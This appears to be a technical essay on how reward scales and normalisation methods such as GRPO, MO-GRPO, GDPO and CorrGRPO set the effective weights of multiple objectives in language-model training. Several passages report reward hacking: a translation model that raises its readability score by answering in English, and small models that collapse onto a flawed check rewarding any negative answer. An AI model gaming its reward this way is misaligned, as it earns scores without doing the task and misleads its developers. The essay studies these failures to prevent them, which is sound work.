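Ichihara and colleagues first tested this in a bandit problem, where an algorithm repeatedly chose among 50 options, each with a hidden quality, and learned from the rewards. The first and third rewards equalled the quality plus noise, with standard deviations of 10 and 0.1 respectively. The second had noise with a standard deviation of 1, minus a tenth of the first reward, so the two would tend to move in opposite directions. Plain GRPO learned the second and third rewards slowly or not at all. MO-GRPO, the same algorithm except that it standardises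 the rewards before adding them, found a better policy faster.

But on average, all three rewards rise with the same hidden quality, so no option is good on one objective and bad on another. The experiment therefore shows noise in one score drowning out accurate information in another, not a distorted trade-off. The earlier Gaussian example was similar, since noise in the second score reduced the improvement in both objectives.

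Their translation experiments come closer to a real trade-off. They trained three language models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward was BLEURT, a learned measure of how accurate a translation is. The other was jReadability, a formula for how easy a Japanese text is to read. After training, GPT-4o-mini compared each model's translations with those of the same model before training:

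| Model | Training | BLEURT | Readability | Win rate against untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina | None | 0.66 | 0.70 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen | None | 0.67 | 0.66 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama | None | 0.65 | 0.67 | – |
| | GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| | MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

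In all three cases, plain GRPO raised readability and lowered accuracy. Llama's result was the worst because the model learned to raise its readability score by not writing in Japanese. In one example, it answered with a simplified English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability.

The spreads of the two scores fit the theorem. Both scores lie roughly between 0 and 1, but the standard deviation of readability for Llama's translations was 2.4 to 3.4 times that of BLEURT, depending on the kind of text. If the scores were uncorrelated and the ratio were 3, the advantage under equal weights would have a correlation of 0.95 with readability and 0.32 with BLEURT. However, these standard deviations come from translations of different sentences, whereas GRPO compares translations of the same sentence. The training curves for Sarashina are better evidence on this point, and they show that readability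 varied more than BLEURT throughout training.

Unequal spreads explain only part of the damage. In a parallel experiment on Chinese, with a different readability measure, GRPO raised the share of Llama's outputs that weren't in Chinese from 15% to 69%. When Ichihara and colleagues added a heavy penalty for these outputs to the readability score, the share fell to about 1%, and GRPO's win rate against the untrained model rose from 33.2% to 71.5%, close to the 74.0% of MO-GRPO with the same penalty. The penalised score still varied more than BLEURT, so the mismatch remained. The collapse seems to have required both a large effective weight on readability, which made it worthwhile to sacrifice accuracy, and an easy way to score well on readability without translating.

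Sometimes the mismatch did no visible harm. With Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model, GRPO raised readability from 0.66 to 0.69 and left BLEURT at 0.68. If a policy can improve one objective without hurting the other, their weights matter less.

A third experiment combined a general reward model with a score for keeping answers close to a reference length. Qwen's average reward score before training was 5.55, while the length score can't exceed 1. GRPO raised the reward score to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. MO-GRPO ended with 5.51 and 0.44, close to the starting scores. Ichihara and colleagues consider this the right outcome for two conflicting objectives, but a developer who wanted better answers might prefer GRPO's result. The experiment had no outside judge to assess which result was better.

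The same pattern appears in speech. *FlowTTS-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training text-to-speech models, tests a weighted sum without normalisation by the standard deviation. Predicted sound quality improved faster, while similarity to the target speaker's voice, the score with the smaller standard deviation, improved more slowly.

### Choosing among candidates without training

The same arithmetic applies when a developer uses reward scores to select text instead of training on them. *Swiss-Knife* (Karmakar, Parvatikar and colleagues, 2026) leaves the main language model unchanged. At each step of a response, a smaller model proposes seven continuations. Three scorers rate them for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and a tournament based on the weighted scores helps choose the continuation.

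Their third theorem has three parts. First, without normalisation, an objective's influence on the ranking is proportional to $w_k$ times the standard deviation of its scores among the candidates. The proof is the substitution used above for GRPO, except that a ranking doesn't need the division by $\sigma$. Second, if we standardise each objective's scores among the candidates first, its influence is exactly $w_k$, and changing a scorer's unit or zero can't affect the ranking. The third part covers which trade-offs the weights can reach, and supports the case for tuning discussed below.

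Karmakar and colleagues also measured median standard deviations of 0.0050 for harmlessness, 0.0035 for helpfulness and 0.0008 for honesty. All three scorers are small add-ons to the same language model, trained by the same method, yet the widest scale is more than six times the narrowest. According to the paper, equal weights give harmlessness 52.2% of the influence, helpfulness 39.0% and honesty 8.9%, instead of a third each.

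The paper doesn't give the formula for these shares. Dividing each median by the sum of the three gives 54%, 38% and 9%, which is close to the reported shares, but rounding of the medians can't account for the difference. The shares may be averages over many steps. They also depend on how influence is defined. Honesty contributes 9% of the sum of the standard deviations, but if the scores are uncorrelated, it contributes less than 2% of the variance of the total, and its correlation with the total is 0.13, compared with 0.58 if all three standard deviations were equal.

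To test the theorem, Karmakar and colleagues switched off normalisation and compared the results on 60 prompts with seven sets of weights. A language model judged the responses:

| Measure | With normalisation | Without | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.660 | 0.414 | −0.246 |
| Quality, including helpfulness | 0.792 | 0.596 | −0.196 |
| Safety | 0.963 | 0.971 | not significant |

Objectives with a narrower spread of scores suffered more. Honesty has the narrowest spread and suffered most, while safety has the widest and didn't suffer.

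Other details suggest that something besides the difference in scales caused much of the damage. By the paper's calculation, helpfulness had 39% of the influence without normalisation, more than its intended third, but quality still fell sharply. The setting that gives honesty all the weight is stronger evidence, because the other two scores drop out of the sum and differences between their scales can't matter. Honesty at that setting was still only 0.396 without normalisation, compared with 0.649 with it (on twice as many prompts).

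Normalisation's second role in this system is to balance the objective scores against the tournament ratings, which also depend on how fluent each continuation is. The final choice uses both. With normalisation the two terms were about the same size, but without it the tournament term was 524 times as large. The objective scores then had almost no direct effect on the final choice, whatever their weights. Karmakar and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment removed normalisation everywhere at once, so it can't separate the two roles.

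The first part of the theorem follows from algebra, so it doesn't depend on this experiment. But equal influence over a ranking didn't give much control over the responses. Even with normalisation, the correlation between an objective's weight and its result was only 0.21, not statistically significant with seven weight settings. Putting all the weight on honesty produced less honest responses than splitting it evenly between honesty and harmlessness.

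### Can developers just tune the weights?

A developer might reply that weights are tuned by results, so a value such as 0.7 needn't mean anything by itself. The third part of the theorem by Karmakar and colleagues supports this reply by showing that rescaling the scores doesn't change which trade-offs are available. Both before and after rescaling, a weighted sum can select any candidate on the outward-bulging parts of the Pareto frontier but misses those in dents. Rescaling changes only the weights that lead to each candidate. If a scale becomes $a_k$ times as wide, dividing its weight by $a_k$ restores the original choice.

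The same holds for the exact solution in training. In the earlier example with the halved helpfulness scale, weights of 0.46 and 0.54 restore the original policy exactly if the developer also lowers $\beta$ from 0.1 to about 0.077. A developer who tries enough settings and judges the resulting policies directly can therefore find as good a trade-off on one set of scales as on another, as long as the reward models, reference policy and prompts stay fixed.

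However, tuned weights can fail when something other than the reward functions changes, such as the size of the model. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, trained two sizes of the same language model on mathematics problems. One reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The other was a deliberately flawed check that gave 1 for any negative answer, although the correct answer was negative for only about 5% of the problems. With weights of 0.9 on correctness and 0.1 on the flawed check, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 61.6% of test problems within four attempts, nearly as many as with correctness alone (63.4%). The 1.7-billion-parameter model solved only 4.0%, compared with 48.1% for correctness alone, and gave negative answers almost every time. Lowering the weight on the flawed check delayed the smaller model's collapse, but it eventually collapsed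 at every weight from 0.1 to 0.5.

Both rewards were 0 or 1 throughout, so no reward model had changed its unit. What differed was how often each reward varied within a group. Suppose that a small model attempts a hard problem eight times, gets it wrong every time, and happens to give a negative answer once. Correctness has no spread in this group. If the flawed check has weight $w$, the negative answer gets a total of $w$ and the others get 0. The mean is $w/8$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt7\,w/8$, so the advantage of the negative answer is

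$$\frac{w-w/8}{\sqrt7\,w/8}=\sqrt7\approx2.65 .$$

The weight cancels out, so GRPO reinforces the negative answer just as strongly with a weight of 0.01 as with 0.5. A stronger model solves more problems, so this happens in fewer of its groups.

A weight can also fail when the developer changes the second objective. Li and colleagues replaced the flawed check with a reward for answers under 200 tokens and kept the weights of 0.9 and 0.1, which had worked for the larger model. That model then replied with bare guesses of about nine tokens and solved only 21.3% of the problems. Liu and colleagues likewise report that when one objective is much easier than the others, a model often maximises the easy one regardless of the weights.

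Replacing a reward model causes a more direct problem. The two calibrated safety models described earlier had scales that differed by a factor of 2.6. If the developer switched to the more accurate one but kept the tuned weights of 0.3 and 0.7, safety's share of the combined weight, measured on the old scale, would rise from 70% to about 86%. The developer would have to retune the weights after every upgrade or find a way to carry the old priority over to the new scale.

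A developer can split each weight into a factor that corrects for scale and a factor that sets emphasis. *Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) does this for rewards that measure how well a summary covers the right topics and whether it has the right length. The first factor is one divided by the score's standard deviation, estimated on about 5% of the training data. The second is 2 for topics and 1 for length. If the standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.3, the weights are 20 and 3.3. That looks like a priority of six to one, but after accounting for scale, the topic reward has twice the influence of the length reward, as intended. If a new topic model produced scores with a wider spread, the developer could re-estimate the first factor and keep the second. The researchers chose the 2 partly by its performance on development data, so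 it isn't purely a judgment of how much topics matter.

Tuning also doesn't help when users set the weights themselves. Gupta and colleagues train a single policy that takes the weights in its prompt, such as 0.3 for helpfulness and 0.7 for harmlessness. During training, the policy generates two responses and learns to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum of reward scores. Doubling both sets of scores would make no difference, since only the order of the sums matters. But halving the helpfulness scores alone would reverse the order of the two responses in the first example, and the policy would learn to prefer the second response when a user asks for 0.3 and 0.7. A user who disliked the result could change the weights, but could no longer read them as percentages of importance, which is how Gupta and colleagues describe them.

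They guard against this by rescaling all rewards linearly to a range of roughly 0 to 1. Two rewards with similar ranges can still differ threefold in spread, as the translation scores showed. The scaling seems to have worked well enough here, because the policies for eleven evenly spaced weight settings were spread evenly along the Pareto frontier. That frontier was scored with the same reward models used in training, so the result shows how the policy responds to the scales, but not whether the scales match what users mean.

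Evenly spaced settings can give a misleading picture of a frontier when the spreads differ. If one score is five times as wide as the other, the settings translate as follows:

| Weight on the narrow score | Its share of the effective weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.25 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 0.75 | 38% |
| 1 | 100% |

A developer who trained these five policies would get three in which the wide score has more than 80% of the influence and none in which the narrow score has a modest lead. The developer might wrongly conclude that the two objectives hardly allow a compromise, because the compromises lie between the last two settings. Karmakar and colleagues make the same point about random weights, which over-represent objectives with wide scores.

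In *ParetoSlider*, Golan, Finkelson and colleagues (2026) trained an image-generation model with a slider between photographs and sketches. When they added the two rewards before computing the advantage, the middle setting of 0.5 and 0.5 produced photographs. The same setting produced a blend of the two styles when they standardised each reward separately and then combined the training losses. They also trained separate models with fixed weights on the summed rewards. Those models produced only two trade-offs that no other trade-off beat on both objectives, compared with five for the slider model.

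Different scales are probably only part of the explanation, because Golan and colleagues changed how the objectives enter the loss as well as how the rewards are scaled. A third version also kept the rewards separate but concentrated on whichever objective was furthest behind, and it too produced photographs at the middle setting.

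## Does normalising each reward make the weights meaningful?

Normalising rewards gives each weight a definite meaning, which is how strongly the objective's typical variation influences training. Developers usually want the weight to show how much that variation is worth, but this can't be calculated from the scores. Most disagreement among researchers is about the narrower questions of which variation to treat as typical and what goes wrong when it is very small.

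### Three ways to set the unit

The common methods all subtract a centre from each score and divide by a spread. Min–max scaling uses the lowest and highest scores in some set of responses:

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-r_{\min}}{r_{\max}-r_{\min}} .$$

Min-max normalisation sets the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1. Gupta and colleagues scaled their rewards to roughly this range. However, the two most extreme responses determine the scale for all the others. If one garbled response scores ten times further below the average than any other, the ordinary responses bunch together near 1.

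Standardisation with fixed reference statistics uses the mean and standard deviation of the scores on a reference set, and keeps both numbers unchanged during training:

$$\tilde r=\frac{r-\mu_{\text{ref}}}{\sigma_{\text{ref}}} .$$

*Quark Medical Alignment* uses Reference-Frozen Normalization to put all its medical rewards on one stable scale. It then changes the weights during training according to how difficult an objective is, how risky the response looks and how much the rewards overlap. The weights therefore reflect more than the importance of each objective, even though the rewards share a stable scale.

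Standardisation within each group uses only the $G$ responses that the policy has just sampled for one prompt:

$$\tilde r_j=\frac{r_j-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)} .$$

MO-GRPO and GDPO both do this for each reward separately before adding the results.

An invented example shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a safety model's scores on a reference set run from −5 to 5 with a standard deviation of 2. Four answers to a gardening question score 1.0, 1.1, 1.1 and 1.2. Four answers to a question about mixing chemicals score −3, 1, 1 and 5. The gap between the safest and least safe answer is then:

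| Method | Gardening | Chemicals |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.2 | 8 |
| Min–max over the reference set | 0.02 | 0.8 |
| Fixed reference statistics | 0.1 | 4 |
| Within-group standardisation | 2.4 | 2.4 |

The first three rows keep the chemicals gap 40 times as wide as the gardening gap. Within-group standardisation makes the two equal.

If we multiply every safety score by ten and add three, the normalised scores stay the same, provided we recompute the statistics. All three methods therefore remove the arbitrary unit of a Bradley–Terry score. Within-group standardisation also removes a unit or offset that varies between prompts, as a Bradley–Terry score's offset can.

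Such offsets can distort the other two methods. Suppose safety scores have a standard deviation of 1 among answers to the same prompt, but the average score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. The standard deviation of the pooled scores is $\sqrt{1+9}\approx3.2$. Dividing by it reduces the spread among answers to the same prompt to 0.32, so safety gets less than a third of its intended effective weight. The offsets that cause this would otherwise have no effect on training. Subtracting each prompt's mean before computing the reference spread prevents this.

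### How GDPO works

As the example from Liu and colleagues showed, GRPO gives a group of two responses with totals of 0 and 1 the same advantages as a group with totals of 0 and 2. If one reward is for correctness and the other for format, each worth 0 or 1, the better response earned one reward in the first group and both in the second. Liu and colleagues argue that the second group should produce a stronger signal. GRPO maps the six possible pairs of totals, ignoring order, to only two results. Equal totals give advantages of 0 and 0, and unequal totals always give −0.71 and 0.71.

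Their remedy has three steps. GDPO standardises each reward within the group, adds the results with the developer's weights, and then standardises these sums across all the prompts in the training batch:

$$A_k^{(j)}=\frac{r_k^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}(r_k)}{\operatorname{std}(r_k)},\qquad A^{(j)}=\sum_k w_k A_k^{(j)},\qquad \hat A^{(j)}=\frac{A^{(j)}-\operatorname{mean}_{\text{batch}}(A)}{\operatorname{std}_{\text{batch}}(A)} .$$

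Before the batch step, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, as before. Totals of 0 and 2 now give −1.41 and 1.41, because the better response gains 0.71 from each reward. The batch step then divides every advantage in the batch by the same number. This keeps the advantages from growing as developers add objectives, while those in the second group stay twice as large as those in the first. Some training runs failed to converge without this step.

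In this example, leaving out the division by the standard deviation would also work, giving advantages of ±0.5 and ±1. Liu and colleagues reply that with more responses or more rewards, leaving it out produces far fewer distinct advantage values than GDPO does. But distinct values are only useful if the differences between them are meaningful, and adding random numbers to the rewards would also produce more distinct values.

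One of their examples doesn't show the difference they claim between GRPO and GDPO. It has three responses with a total reward of 1 each, two of which earned only the first reward and one only the second. GRPO gives all three an advantage of 0, and they write that GDPO would not. But the standardised first reward is 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15, and the second is −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15. With equal weights these cancel, so GDPO also gives zeros, which is correct if the two rewards are worth the same.

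### What GDPO improved

Liu and colleagues compared the two algorithms on tool calling, mathematics and code. For tool calling they trained two small Qwen models on 4,000 examples and averaged five runs. For mathematics they trained three models on 40,000 competition problems, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The table gives the tool-calling results and those on AIME, the hardest of the five mathematics tests:

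| Task | Model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling | 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
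| AIME | DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME | Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

GDPO did better in every row. Across five mathematics tests and three models, it kept more answers within the length limit in all 15 comparisons and was more accurate in ten, with one tie. On AIME, though, both algorithms taught the models to be brief but left all three less accurate than before training. The loss of accuracy was smaller with GDPO.

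They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 24,000 coding problems and tested it on four benchmarks. With rewards for passing tests and for brevity, the share of tests passed was 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points higher with GDPO than with GRPO. When they added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, the pass rates differed by at most 0.7 points, but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs and went over the length limit less often on all four benchmarks.

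These gains don't show that GDPO corrected a mismatch in reward scales. In the mathematics experiment, both rewards were already either 0 or 1. The scales did differ in tool calling, where the correctness reward had six times the range of the format reward. But if that difference was meant to give correctness priority, within-group standardisation removed that priority, and accuracy still rose.

Results on tool calling also show a risk of leaving out normalisation altogether. When Liu and colleagues removed the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, the 1.5B model's accuracy was 29.3%, but none of its answers had the correct format. Both versions of GRPO weigh the two rewards in the same proportion within a group, so that proportion can't explain the failure. A likelier cause is that in some groups only the format varied. Ordinary GRPO scales up the small differences in those groups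 to match those in other groups. Without the division, they are outweighed by groups in which correctness varied by several points.

### When one objective is much easier

Even with normalised rewards, lowering an objective's weight doesn't always make the model meet that objective less often. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and trained the 7B model with length weights of 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. Lowering the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of AIME answers over the length limit by at most 1.3 percentage points with either algorithm, and the share didn't always rise between 0.75 and 0.5. It rose clearly only at 0.25.

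They explain this by the fact that a policy can shorten its answers much more easily than it can get more of them right. In the training curves for the 1.5B model, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 of 500 steps, while correctness fell at first.

Within-group standardisation may make this worse. In a group of 16 answers of which 15 are short enough, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the one long answer gets a length advantage of $-0.94/0.25=-3.75$. A weight of 0.5 reduces this to −1.9, which is as large as the gap in correctness advantage between a correct and a wrong answer in a group where half the answers are correct. The easy objective therefore keeps a strong influence until no answers fail it. The weights worked more predictably once Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers.

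### Do the weights change from prompt to prompt?

Two responses with safety scores of 0.500 and 0.501 have a mean of 0.5005 and a standard deviation of about 0.0007. Their within-group advantages are −0.71 and 0.71, the same as if they had scored 0 and 1. This rescaling helps if the safety model compresses its scores on some prompts, but it magnifies a meaningless difference if the two responses are equally safe.

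*Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026), Alibaba's report on training an assistant that operates a phone, objects to GDPO for a related reason. Dividing each reward by its standard deviation changes its effective weight within every group, which can reverse the order of two responses. For example, with weights of 1 on correctness and 0.75 on brevity, a correct long answer totals 1 and a wrong short answer totals 0.75, so the developer prefers the correct one. In a group of 16 where half the answers are correct and all but one are short, the standard deviations are 0.52 for correctness and 0.25 for brevity. The correct answer then leads by $1/0.52\approx1.9$ on correctness but trails by $0.75/0.25=3$ on brevity, so GDPO reinforces the wrong answer more strongly. In a group where correct answers are rare and half the answers are short, the correct answer would score much higher than the wrong one.

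Ordinary GRPO has a problem of its own here. Once the phone assistant completes a task reliably, its reward also includes a penalty for wasted effort:

$$R=s-\lambda e ,$$

where $s$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $e$ measures the cost of the steps taken, and $\lambda$ is a small weight. If every attempt in a group succeeds, only the penalty varies, and $\lambda$ cancels just as the weight on the flawed check did. A weight of 0.1 then has the same effect as a weight of 1.

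The repair in *Qwen-Planner-Agent* keeps the original sum but sets a floor under the denominator. The floor is the standard deviation that success would have at a chosen success rate $p$:

$$\hat A=\frac{R-\bar R}{\max\!\big(\sigma_R,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\big)} .$$

Suppose $p=0.8$, so the floor is 0.4. If the costs in a fully successful group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and $\lambda=0.1$, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02. The advantages would have a standard deviation of 1 without the floor, but the floor reduces it to 0.05. Doubling $\lambda$ would then double the standard deviation of the advantages, as doubling a weight should.

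In a test on a 27-billion-parameter model, training with this method kept accuracy about the same as with ordinary reinforcement learning and made outputs 32.5% shorter. Without the floor, outputs became shorter still, but accuracy levelled off at a clearly lower value. The test shows that the floor helps when only a minor objective varies. It didn't include GDPO, so it doesn't show how much damage the changing weights do in practice.

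The objection assumes that the weights on the raw rewards were right to begin with. This is reasonable for the phone assistant, because success has a fixed meaning and a developer can decide how much extra effort one success is worth. Two Bradley–Terry models are different because raters' noise and the details of training set their units, so keeping the raw weights would preserve an arbitrary trade-off. Whether within-group standardisation does harm therefore depends on whether the original scales were meaningful.

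### Noise in groups with little to choose between

Dividing by a small spread also enlarges any noise in the scores. Suppose a safety score is the true safety plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. On the chemicals question, true safety varies among the responses with a standard deviation of 1, so it accounts for $1/1.25=80\%$ of the variance in the scores. On the gardening question, it varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 and accounts for only $0.01/0.26\approx4\%$. Within-group standardisation gives both groups advantages of the same size, although those for gardening are almost entirely noise. Dividing by a fixed unit would not remove the noise either, but the gardening advantages would be less than half as large as the chemicals ones.

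Some evidence suggests that a policy learns little from groups of responses whose rewards barely vary. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) trained language models on puzzles, navigation and mathematics with a single reward. They sorted prompts by how much the reward varied among responses to the same prompt, and trained a separate policy on each quarter of the prompts. Performance fell steadily from the quarter with the most variation to the one with the least. When they measured the updates directly, they found that prompts with almost no variation in reward still produced sizeable updates, but these carried almost no useful information.

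They therefore dropped the prompts with the least variation from each update. This raised the peak success rate, averaged over four tasks, from 67.6% to 74.5% with PPO and from 67.5% to 71.2% with GRPO, though it lowered GRPO's result on one task. The benefit disappeared in a game where chance mostly determined the outcome of each move, because high variance there reflected luck and no longer identified useful prompts.

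The experiments didn't test normalising several rewards separately, but they suggest a problem with it. Responses to the same prompt can differ clearly in helpfulness but barely in safety. Dropping the prompt would lose the helpfulness signal, while standardising both scores would give noise in the safety score as much influence as the helpfulness signal. Setting a minimum spread for each objective would avoid both problems, but the developer would have to decide how small a difference in safety is too small to matter.

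### A practitioner's failed attempts

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports four failed attempts to normalise each reward separately. The model was an agent that searched for information over several turns. Its reward combined the accuracy of the answer, how well the sources supported it, the cost of searching, and penalties for redundant searches and for certain actions. The method is called GDPO, and Verma distinguishes it from NVIDIA's algorithm of the same name, but both standardise each reward within the group before adding them.

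The plain version failed, and a version with rewards for search strategy was unstable. A third ran out of memory at about step 213, and a fourth had learned nothing by about step 250. None of the four did as well as the earlier setup, which combined the rewards into one number and made the behavioural rewards depend on the answer's accuracy.

Verma blames correlation between the rewards. An agent that searches well tends to support its answers better but also to spend more, so the separately standardised rewards partly cancel. The cancellation comes from the cost penalty rather than from correlation alone, because accuracy and support also rise together but would reinforce each other. If accuracy and cost each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, accuracy minus cost has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{2-1.6}\approx0.63$, and most of the accuracy signal is lost.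 A small penalty on the raw scale would have left that signal nearly intact.

On this reading, the attempts failed because equal influence was the wrong trade-off for a search agent that needs to spend to find answers. But the evidence is weak, because Verma recorded no best score for the first two versions, one failure was a memory problem, and the versions differed in more than normalisation.

### Newer repairs

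Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, use fixed statistics to put the objectives on a common scale and leave the differences between prompts alone. They first calibrate the helpfulness and safety scores with statistics from 512 prompts set aside for the purpose. For each prompt they subtract the group's mean from each score, which gives two centred scores $B_1$ and $B_2$. They then divide both by the same number:

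$$A_i=\frac{B_i-\operatorname{mean}(B_i)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(B_1+B_2)}} ,$$

where the mean and variance are taken over the whole batch. Because the denominator is the same for both objectives and every prompt in the batch, a small safety difference on a gardening question stays small.

In the main part of the method, Fang and colleagues then compute a gradient for each objective, which is the change to the policy's parameters that would raise that objective fastest. If the two gradients conflict, they remove the conflicting parts. If the gradients are compatible but one is much longer, they shift the balance slightly towards the shorter one. With their settings, a gradient nine times as long as the other would have about 7.4 times the influence if the angle between them were 60 degrees, so the calibrated scales still largely determine the balance.

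They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and averaged the results over three sets of prompts:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| ORPG without the gradient adjustments | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 |

The third row is the most informative about normalisation. Its method uses fixed calibration and one shared denominator, then adds the two gradients. It matched GDPO on helpfulness and beat it on harmlessness. It also limits the size of each objective's update separately, so the shared denominator may not fully explain these results. GDPO barely improved on GRPO. If both used the calibrated scores, there would have been little mismatch left for GDPO to correct.

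The same reward models that trained the policies also graded them, so the results don't show whether people would like the answers better. In a separate mathematics experiment, Fang and colleagues found that GDPO gave shorter but slightly less accurate answers than GRPO (59.3% accuracy compared with 60.7%). The advantage Liu and colleagues found for GDPO may therefore depend on the setup.

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, change only the denominator. They keep the weighted sum of the raw rewards and subtract its mean, as GRPO does. But instead of the standard deviation of the total, they divide by the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. For two rewards with standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ and correlation $\rho$, the denominators are

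$$\text{GRPO: }\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2+2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2},\qquad \text{CorrGRPO: }\sqrt{2+2\rho}.$$

The method changes how much one prompt counts compared with another. It never changes the order of a prompt's responses or the relative weights of the objectives, because all responses to a prompt have the same denominator. If only one reward varies, the denominator is 1, and scores of 0.500 and 0.501 get advantages of just −0.0005 and +0.0005.

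The formula could produce enormous advantages when two rewards are perfectly opposed. Suppose half the responses earn only a reward worth 1 and the other half earn only a reward worth 0.5. The correlation is −1, so the denominator is just the small constant added to prevent division by zero. Each response's total reward still differs from the mean by 0.25, and the formula divides that difference by the constant.

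Hu and colleagues trained four sizes of a coding model with seven rewards, whose weights ranged from 0.05 for valid syntax to 0.6 for passing all tests. This is the average share of problems solved on four benchmarks:

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | CorrGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 26.0% | 26.0% | 28.1% |
| 1.5B | 35.6% | 35.4% | 36.4% |
| 3B | 43.3% | 43.4% | 45.6% |
| 7B | 47.3% | 48.9% | 51.5% |

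GDPO matched GRPO except on the largest model, and CorrGRPO did best at every size. Most of these rewards were simple checks with a clear meaning, so the developers' weights on the raw scores were worth preserving. With two learned reward models whose units are arbitrary, CorrGRPO would also preserve the mismatch between those units. As Hu and colleagues acknowledge, CorrGRPO doesn't correct biased or badly specified rewards, and the results still depend on the weights.

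### Equal influence is not equal improvement

The earlier example with Gaussian noise shows what standardisation achieves even when it works perfectly. The first reward model is exact, while noise with a variance of 3 gives the second one's scores a standard deviation of 2. Standardising halves those scores:

$$S=V_1+\frac{V_2+\varepsilon}{2},\qquad \operatorname{Var}(S)=1+1=2 .$$

Each standardised score now has a correlation of 0.71 with the sum, so the two have equal influence. For responses two standard deviations above average, $S=2\sqrt2$, and the expected true improvements are

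$$\mathbb{E}[V_1\mid S]=\frac{1}{2}\cdot2\sqrt2\approx1.41,\qquad \mathbb{E}[V_2\mid S]=\frac{0.5}{2}\cdot2\sqrt2\approx0.71 .$$

The first objective improves twice as much as the second, because three quarters of the variance in the second score is noise. The total improvement is 2.12, compared with 1.79 for the raw scores, so standardising helps here. But it doesn't treat the objectives equally in the sense that a developer might care about. Three reasonable aims lead to three different weights on the raw second score:

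| Aim | Weight on the second score | Improvement in each objective | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal true improvement | 1 | 0.89 and 0.89 | 1.79 |
| Equal influence | 0.5 | 1.41 and 0.71 | 2.12 |
| Largest total improvement | 0.25 | 1.79 and 0.45 | 2.24 |

Normalising the rewards to equal spread is a conventional way to set their influence, but it doesn't show how much each objective is worth. The standard deviation includes both true variation and noise, and someone who could separate the two would still have to decide how much each of the three aims matters.

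The meaning of a weight can also change during training if the developer standardises rewards using the current policy's answers. At first, one standard deviation of safety might separate a dangerous answer from a harmless one. After training has removed most dangerous answers, it might separate two harmless answers with slightly different warnings. A weight of 0.7 on the standardised score gives both differences the same influence. Fixed reference statistics prevent this, but the developer still has to find out what difference in safety one standard deviation represents in the reference set.

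### The same problem with people and moral theories

Economists and philosophers face a similar problem when they try to add up different people's utilities, since choices don't fix the unit of each person's utility. Someone unsure which moral theory is true has the same difficulty comparing how much is at stake under each. One proposal is to normalise by range, so that each person's worst option scores 0 and their best scores 1. *Relative Utilitarianism* (Dhillon and Mertens, 1999) gives axioms that support doing this for people. Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000) proposes a similar rule for moral theories, treating each theory's best available option as equally good and each theory's worst as equally bad.

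Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, argue for dividing by the standard deviation instead. They consider this the most plausible way to give people or theories an "equal say", and prove that it has attractive properties that other normalisations lack. They also show that different assumptions would support different methods.

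Normalising by range and normalising by variance can rank options differently. Suppose there are ten options. Theory A gives five of them a value of 1 and the rest 0, while Theory B gives one a value of 1 and the rest 0. Both theories have a range of 1, so normalising by range makes the gap between good and bad options the same for both. The standard deviations are 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so normalising by variance makes the gap 2 for A and about 3.3 for B. An option that is good only under A therefore ties with the option that is good only under B if we normalise by range, but loses to it if we normalise by variance.

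Each rule has a weakness that also affects reward models. Under range normalisation, a single extreme option can shrink all the other differences, as the garbled response did in min–max scaling. Variance normalisation depends on which options we count. If we add ninety options that are worthless under B and evenly divided under A, B's normalised gap grows from 3.3 to about 10, while A's stays at 2. In training, the options counted are the responses the policy generates, so those responses determine the spread.

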